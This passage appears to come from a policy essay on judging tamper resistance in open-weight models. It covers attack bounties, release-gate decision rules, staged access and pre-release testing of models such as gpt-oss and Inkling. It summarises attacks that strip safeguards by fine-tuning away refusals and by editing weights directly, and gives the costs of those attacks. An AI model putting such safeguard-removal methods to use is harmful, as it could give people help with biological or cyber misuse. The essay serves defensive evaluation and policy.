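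A prize should require the attacked model to stay above a minimum level of usefulness. Otherwise, an entrant could win with a model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly but can no longer write a sentence. The usefulness test should include written answers and have enough questions to be reliable. Using 2,000 questions instead of the 140 in *TamperBench* would cut the margin of error from about eight percentage points to about two.

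The sponsor also has to decide whether to base the minimum MMLU-Pro score for a winning entry on the defended or the undefended model. The TAR model scored 16 percent before any attack, while the undefended model scored 44. If the minimum is 40 percent, entrants must repair damage that the defense caused, and an unclaimed prize may show only that the damage was severe. If the minimum is 14 percent, a nearly useless model can win. A better rule would admit a checkpoint only after its developer had shown that the defense left it about as capable as the undefended model.

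Stating a compute budget lets entrants know what kind of attacker the developer has in mind and limits the cost of checking entries. If each attack may use up to $1,000 of computing, running 50 entries once each could cost the sponsor $50,000, more than many prizes. Under that limit, an unclaimed prize is no evidence that the safeguard would withstand an attacker who can spend $5,000.

**Pay for partial results.** The Twofish designers paid for the best analysis, and OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success, though only at its own discretion. Entrants can plan better with a fixed schedule, such as this one with invented figures:

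| What the entrant shows | Payment |
|---|---|
| Restores the knowledge for under $100 of computing and keeps the model useful | $40,000 |
| Does the same for $100 to $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Restores the knowledge, but the model falls below the usefulness floor | $5,000 |
| Carries out an approved plan, documents it fully and fails | $3,000 |

The highest payment goes to the cheapest attack because the most people could repeat it. The payment in the last row is for the evidence most often missing from the public record, and it also reduces the risk for entrants. Someone with a 20 percent chance of winning $20,000 and an 80 percent chance of receiving $3,000 can expect $6,400 on average, compared with $4,000 without the smaller payment. At $125 an hour, that is enough to cover 51 hours of work instead of 32.

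To avoid paying for token efforts, the sponsor would have to approve each plan in advance and limit the number of teams. It could also favor different methods, since repeated failures of one method soon stop adding evidence. With these conditions, the arrangement in the last row works like a small contract. Research grants also pay for attempts. *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, lists the question of whether filtering hazardous training data really reduces what a fine-tuned model can do.

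The sponsor should commit in advance to publishing the number of teams, the kinds of attack they tried, the resources each attack used and whether it worked. Instructions for working attacks can stay private. If the sponsor controls both the announcement and the evidence, it can hide a successful attack or dispute it, as the music industry group did. An independent organization should therefore write the rules, run the checks and publish the results.

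Companies often ask people who find software flaws to stay silent until a patch is ready. Silence gives less protection for published weights because they cannot be patched. Delaying disclosure may keep a working method from some attackers, but it also keeps news of the break from people deciding whether to rely on the same defense for another model.

### Getting the weights to the attackers

Entrants need a model's weights to fine-tune or edit it. OpenAI's biology program avoids this problem because contestants use prompts to attack models that stay on the company's servers. For an open-weight model, the simplest solution is to open the bounty after release, when anyone can take part. But by then, a successful attack can only inform decisions about later models.

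Opening the bounty earlier means giving unreleased weights to the people most skilled at stripping their safeguards. Suppose each team has a 1 percent chance of leaking them, by accident or on purpose. With 20 teams, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

and with 500 teams it is over 99 percent. A leak amounts to a release with an untested safeguard. The sponsor would therefore have to admit only a few trusted teams, and lose the variety that makes a public contest worth running.

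The sponsor could instead let teams work on its computers and stop them from copying the weights. This would be expensive, and some attackers would find the available software restrictive. But it would answer one of Schneier's objections, because the sponsor could record every attempt and know how much analysis the teams had done.

A developer that opened a bounty shortly before a planned release would also be under pressure to keep it short. When METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning tests for gpt-oss, OpenAI's guidelines limited the review to improvements the company could make within 14 business days. A short bounty could miss attacks that take years to find. Post-quantum submissions that had survived their first year of public review kept failing for five more years.

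A public bounty on a stand-in model could run for much longer. A developer could apply its defense to a small model, suppress medical knowledge instead of weapons knowledge, publish the weights and leave the prize open for a year or more while it built the larger model. The result would be evidence about the method and the small model, so the developer would still need a few trusted teams with controlled access to test the larger one. Their job would be narrower, because they could run the strongest attacks from the public bounty on both models and check that the larger one takes at least as much training text and computation to break.

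## Using the public attack record in a decision to release weights

A developer with a finished model must eventually publish the weights or keep them. To help with that decision, a release gate needs an answer before the weights go out, an answer about the exact checkpoint, a known rate of error, and a person or organization that answers for the result. Published attacks on defenses supply little of this on their own:

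| What a gate needs | What the public record offers |
|---|---|
| An answer before release | Outsiders publish when they finish, which took four months for TAR |
| An answer about this checkpoint | Results for earlier models, most of them small |
| A known error rate | No count of failed attacks, and so no way to calculate a rate |
| Someone answerable | Attackers who vouch for their own papers, but nobody who vouches for the release |

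Bernstein could estimate how often public review misses a weak cipher because NIST had published a complete list of submissions, but nobody keeps such a list for safeguards.

Developers can also test a different checkpoint from the one they release. OpenAI ran its tampering tests on a near-final version of gpt-oss, and warns that the results are not exactly comparable with those for the released model. A release gate could require the developer to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested file and to repeat a sample of the tests if the published file differs.

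### What each mistake costs

A gate can pass a model that people then use to cause serious harm, or refuse a model that would have caused little. Let *d* be the chance that the model is dangerous without its safeguards, and *f* the chance that attackers can remove the safeguards of such a model. Publishing is then a mistake with probability *d* × *f*, and it has the lower expected cost when

d × f < cost of a wrong refusal ÷ (cost of a wrong pass + cost of a wrong refusal)

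If a wrong pass is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the right-hand side is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8 percent. A model with a 2 percent chance of being dangerous then passes even if its safeguards are certain to fail. A model with a 50 percent chance passes only if *f* is below 9.5 percent. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 defenses, a defense that had withstood one competent attack was still unsound about two times in three, so a clean record does not bring *f* close to 9.5 percent.

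The ratio of 20 is invented, and people can reasonably disagree about it. One argument for a high ratio is that a developer who withholds the weights can still release them later, but a release can never be reversed. In July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reported a pilot study of how AI models respond to terrorist misuse, which found almost no guardrails left on open models whose refusals other people had removed. A wrong pass could also hurt supporters of open models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* warns that a single misuse could turn the public against openness.

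The argument for a lower ratio is that refusing a release may prevent very little harm. As *Beyond the Binary* points out, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. If a comparable model is already available, a wrong pass adds little harm, while a refusal still denies the developer and its users the full benefit of the release.

### From a method to a new checkpoint

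Most of the public record concerns models far smaller than those a release gate would have to cover. Qi and colleagues attacked checkpoints with seven and eight billion weights, and the models in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* have between one and nine billion. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, about 120 times as many as the larger model Qi and colleagues attacked.

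Inkling differs in architecture as well as size from the Llama models on which Qi and colleagues tested TAR and representation noising. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain parallel groups of weights, called experts, and send each token through 6 of 256 experts plus 2 that are always active. The Llama models have no experts. A defense that scrambles the processing of harmful text might change only the experts that handle this text in training, and an attacker might then teach the others to process it. This is a guess, but a developer could not rule it out from results on a Llama model. Inkling also accepts images and audio, which neither defense was designed to cover.

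The defense may change as developers scale it up. TAR's training took 48,000 simulated attack steps for each weapons domain on a model with eight billion weights. On a far larger model, a developer would be tempted to shorten the simulations, as Kuo and colleagues did when they rebuilt TAR.

Data filtering worked for some research teams but not for gpt-oss, so a developer who had cited those successes as evidence about gpt-oss would have been wrong. OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether this had worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they removed the refusals from both, the two models performed about equally well on biology.

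A model's size can also make an attack harder. The most expensive attack in the main test of representation noising cost less than two dollars, but that price doesn't indicate what fine-tuning Inkling would cost. Just running Inkling at full precision takes at least two terabytes of graphics memory, for example 16 Nvidia H200 chips. A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes. These requirements exclude most individuals, but a group that rents the hardware once can share the altered weights.

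A successful attack on a defense is better evidence about new models than a clean record is. If the attack exploits the defense's central idea, the next model that uses it is likely to have the same weakness, and the developer can check by running the published attack. If the defense has only a clean record on a small model, the developer has no comparable test to run on the new one.

### Refusing to rely on a broken method

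A simple rule would bar a developer from citing a defense that outsiders have broken, unless the developer shows that the attack fails on its own checkpoint. Suppose a company had planned to release a TAR-protected model in January 2025, relying on the original claim by Tamirisa and colleagues. After Qi and colleagues published their results in December 2024, the company would have had to drop that argument or repeat the attacks and show that its model withstood them.

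The rule excludes only an argument for release, so the company could still publish if it showed that the model was harmless without TAR. Thinking Machines treats ordinary refusal training similarly. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites research showing that refusals are shallow, including a finding that they depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. Thinking Machines tested Inkling with the refusals suppressed, and in the model card it advises companies that deploy the model to add their own filters.

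A rule that rejects only defenses with a published break would wrongly pass a weak method that nobody has attacked. It could even encourage developers to choose obscure methods over openly documented ones such as TAR. The rule should therefore also exclude any method that outsiders have had no chance to test.

Reading a break too broadly would lead to wrong refusals. A developer might rely on the TAR team's later, narrower claim, for instance to keep customers from damaging a safeguard by accident, and a blanket veto would rule out that reasonable argument. The break may also be mistaken or may concern a poor copy of the defense. Letting the developer rerun the attack limits these errors, but this takes enough computing for repeated runs to give a meaningful result.

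### Requiring time under public attack

A release gate could instead require a defense to have been open to public attack for a set period. For TAR, a three-month wait would have ended in November 2024, a few weeks before the first published break, while a six-month wait would have included the break. But one case is not enough to determine the right period, and it's possible that nobody will attack the defense during the wait.

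Suppose that in any given month there is a 5 percent chance that someone publishes a break of a particular weak defense. The chance that it still looks unbroken is

after 6 months: 0.95⁶ ≈ 74 percent

after 24 months: 0.95²⁴ ≈ 29 percent

Nearly three in four such defenses would therefore pass a six-month wait. If attackers took more interest and the monthly chance were 30 percent, only 12 percent would survive six months. A better gate would require a number of serious attempts instead of a number of months, for example attempts by three outside teams that used different methods and reported their results. A bounty could attract those attempts.

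The harm from a wrong refusal depends on when the waiting period starts. A six-month wait that began when the model was finished could roughly double the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. If the wait began when the inventors published the method, the developer could train the model in the meantime and lose little time, but the attacks would have been on other checkpoints. A compromise would be a long wait after the method is published and a short, intensive test of the finished model.

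Any waiting rule also favors old defenses over new ones. If a new method appears in March and the release is due in June, the developer can cite only the older method, even if everyone expects the new one to be stronger. This is a reason to let the developer use the new method without claiming credit for it.

### Opening access in stages

Thinking Machines published its case for staged release on July 31, 2026, shortly after it had released the weights of Inkling and a lighter model, Inkling-Small. The company argues that safety depends on the model and on how well prepared everyone else is to cope with misuse. Defenders prepare by working with capable models, but wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse them. Its answer is to widen access step by step:

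| Who gets access | What they can do | What the developer hopes to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders | Send requests to a hosted model | Time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune a hosted model | New tools that detect and block misuse |
| Vetted safety researchers | Inspect the model's internal workings | Knowledge of how its safeguards fail |
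| The public | Use a monitored service | Evidence of the misuse to expect after release |
| Everyone | Download the weights | Full openness |

The researchers in the third row are the outside attackers a gate would need. Thinking Machines compares their work to crash tests for cars. The company does not regard the steps as a schedule that must end in publication. A developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and a model it held back may become safer to publish as defenses improve.

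A hosted fine-tuning service is the step that most resembles tampering. Thinking Machines sells one called Tinker, and in August it offered grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. But testers on such a service can make only the changes that the provider's software allows. The copies of TAR and SEAM failed when Kuo and colleagues edited the weights directly, and customers who could only fine-tune the models would never have discovered this.

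Filtering the training data on a hosted service creates another problem. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who uses hosted fine-tuning to prepare for an open release will usually not want to restrict the data, since the aim is to see what people will do once nobody can stop them. But Thinking Machines lists the provider's ability to maintain guardrails as an advantage. A developer could do both by letting vetted testers train on anything while filtering ordinary customers' data, but it would then learn mostly what testers try.

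Legal terms also affect the attack record. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test safeguards in good faith, and that some prohibit such tests. If the terms of a staged release deter researchers from attacking it, the absence of successful attacks would be weak evidence that the defense works.

Thinking Machines has not yet specified what evidence would justify moving to the next step, how to allow for uncertainty, what would halt progress or how to measure society's readiness, though it plans to publish a fuller framework. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on July 15 that Inkling's weights were already available for download and that Inkling-Small's would follow after testing. The smaller model's weights were out by the end of the month, so its public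 preview lasted 16 days at most. Four outside organizations had tested Inkling before release, and the company had concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk, which made a longer process less necessary. But the releases provide little evidence of how the steps would work for a model that does pose a risk.

A staged release can lead a developer to release weights it should have withheld, if malicious users behave well during the monitored period and wait for the weights. It can also lead a developer to withhold weights it should have released, if the model never leaves the hosted service. Researchers outside the vetted group then cannot study the model's internal workings, and Thinking Machines itself credits open weights with the discovery that models' refusals are shallow.

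Some techniques offer a middle course by letting people run part of a model on their own machines while the developer keeps the rest. Casper and colleagues doubt that these are ready. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and sending data back and forth for every token slows the model down. So far, encrypting the whole model so that only the developer can prepare its inputs works only for models with tens of millions of weights, which are thousands of times too small.

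### Supplying an official or contracted tester

The public attack record is most useful to an organization that has to test a particular model by a deadline. According to Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises donors, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 directs the US government to evaluate frontier models for cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access for its agencies. Qi and colleagues took up to eleven weeks to test TAR's first checkpoint. An agency that had to design its attacks from scratch would probably run out of time, but if attacks on the developer's chosen defense were already published, it could run those on the first day and spend the remaining time looking for new ones.

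If the agency also ran the 360 trials that *TamperBench* requires for one model, it would have to complete 12 a day. That is easy for a model with eight billion weights but very expensive for one the size of Inkling. The agency could save money by using the public record to decide which attacks to drop, though Casper and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows which attacks are redundant.

A contractor could do the same work. FAR.AI, which helped build *TamperBench*, was one of Inkling's four outside testers and examined its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities. Under this arrangement, a named organization tests the right checkpoint before release, which is what the public record lacks most. But other developers may copy a defense because it passed an official test, so one wrong pass can affect several models. A fixed list of attacks also encourages developers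 to prepare for those attacks. Casper and colleagues warn that weak evaluation standards give developers an incentive to game the tests with superficial safeguards. A wrong refusal does less damage here than under an informal rule, because the developer can ask the tester for its evidence and appeal.

Officials have so far concentrated on testing by developers and public agencies. Founders Pledge describes testing by the US and UK government institutes as voluntary, and names the European Union as the furthest ahead because its AI Office gained binding powers over frontier AI on August 2, 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice, as *Beyond the Binary* summarizes it, advises developers to take core safety measures before release, whether or not they publish the weights. Since nobody can monitor a downloaded model, it encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release,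 clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. Qi and colleagues add that 2024 guidance from NIST had begun to suggest durable safeguards for managing the risks of open weights. Officials who follow such guidance have to judge whether a safeguard is durable, and published attacks are the best available evidence.

### Testing the model without its safeguards

A different view is that the gate should ignore tamper resistance. The developer assumes that attackers will remove all safeguards, removes them itself, and measures what the model can then do. In the terms used above, it sets *f* to 1 and estimates only *d*. The public attack record then hardly matters, because the argument for release does not depend on any defense.

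Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a skilled attacker could do with the model. Its researchers assumed the attacker had strong technical infrastructure, specialized data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned the model to stop refusing, which took little effort and left its general abilities intact. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

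One result shows why testing only the released version of a model is misleading. On written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the altered version scored higher than the human experts.

OpenAI compared the altered models with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. A model rated High in biology would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. Averaged across four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity it scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI says these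 results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models put gpt-oss at a disadvantage, because the researchers did not give the others the same harmful training. They also say their own figures might be too low, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A developer's best attempt at an attack has the same weakness as a defender's own tests, since a failure to make the model dangerous may reflect the limits of the people who tried.

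In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight release whose developer had reported such tests beforehand. At least one developer has done so since. Thinking Machines tested Inkling with its refusals suppressed and ran a fine-tuning study to find its worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

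That conclusion, like part of OpenAI's, is about marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds. Marginal risk is a fair test for a single release, but using it alone could let danger accumulate over many releases. Suppose each new model may score up to 4 points above the best existing open model, and serious danger begins 20 points above today's best. Five releases could reach that level even though each one passed the test. OpenAI's researchers recommend considering absolute risk for this reason. Thinking Machines likewise calls a finding of no added capability important but insufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

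This approach therefore works until a model fails the capability test. OpenAI's researchers expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High threshold, and write that safe releases would then require new approaches, such as methods that stop users from tuning a model for certain tasks. They cite TAR as one example. A gate based on unprotected capability postpones the need for tamper resistance until models are most capable, when a mistake would do the most harm.

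### Whether a strict gate would be a ban

A rule that required proven tamper resistance from every open model would stop almost all open releases. *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (November 2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight leading developers. Seven had published the weights of at least one model, including gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's R1. The institute recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven.

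A ban on releasing weights would cause a large loss. Qi and colleagues, who did as much as anyone to discredit existing defenses, call publicly accessible open-weight models critical to developing safe and beneficial models, and their own study depended on checkpoints they could download. Developers who ignored the ban would also continue to publish weights.

This objection mostly disappears if the gate requires tamper resistance only when a model would be dangerous without safeguards. OpenAI's evidence suggests that gpt-oss would have passed without tamper resistance, and Thinking Machines' evidence suggests the same for Inkling. The objection is correct, though, for a model that failed the capability test. No tamper-resistance method has a public record good enough to justify a release that depends on it, so the gate would ban publishing that model for now.

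Whether such a ban is acceptable depends on who should bear the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* places it on the developer, and would open models only where credible evidence shows that the risks can be effectively mitigated. A critic could reply that the science is too weak for anyone to supply that evidence, so the rule is not really a test. Staged access lets the developer avoid complete secrecy by offering the model as a monitored service and publishing the weights later if better evidence appears. This will not satisfy people who want open models so that no company controls access to them.

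### Credit for making attacks more expensive

A pass-or-fail gate gives developers no reason to install a defense that helps but cannot stop every attacker. Casper and colleagues observe that companies already have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models, because the research is risky and the reward is limited. They argue that several imperfect measures can together reduce risk substantially, and Qi and colleagues also see value in partial defenses.

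Some methods appear to raise those costs. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Stephen Casper says that filtering hazardous text out of the training data improved tamper resistance about tenfold over earlier methods applied after training. The benefit depends on the starting cost, because a two-dollar attack made ten times as expensive still costs only twenty dollars. Filtering may do more by forcing the attacker to find hazardous text.

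Suppose 1,000 people would like a version of a model without its safeguards. At a price of $2, half of them make one. A defense raises the price to $2,000, and only ten still go ahead. If each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of sharing the result publicly, the chance that at least one altered copy appears is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

compared with near certainty before. If the price were $20,000 and only two people paid it, the chance would be 19 percent. The defense does reduce the danger, but much less than the fall from 500 attackers to ten suggests, because the other 990 people can download the shared copy.

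Making attacks more expensive therefore helps most when the people who pay for them keep the results to themselves, or when even a short delay is valuable because defenders are using it to repair their systems. A gate could account for this by letting a developer cite the measured cost of the cheapest known attack in its case for a borderline model, provided that outsiders had tried to find a cheaper one. In the formula, this would lower *f* slightly without bringing it near zero. A model that was very likely to be dangerous would still fail, but a developer whose model fell just short would have a reason to install the best defense available and to pay outsiders to attack it.
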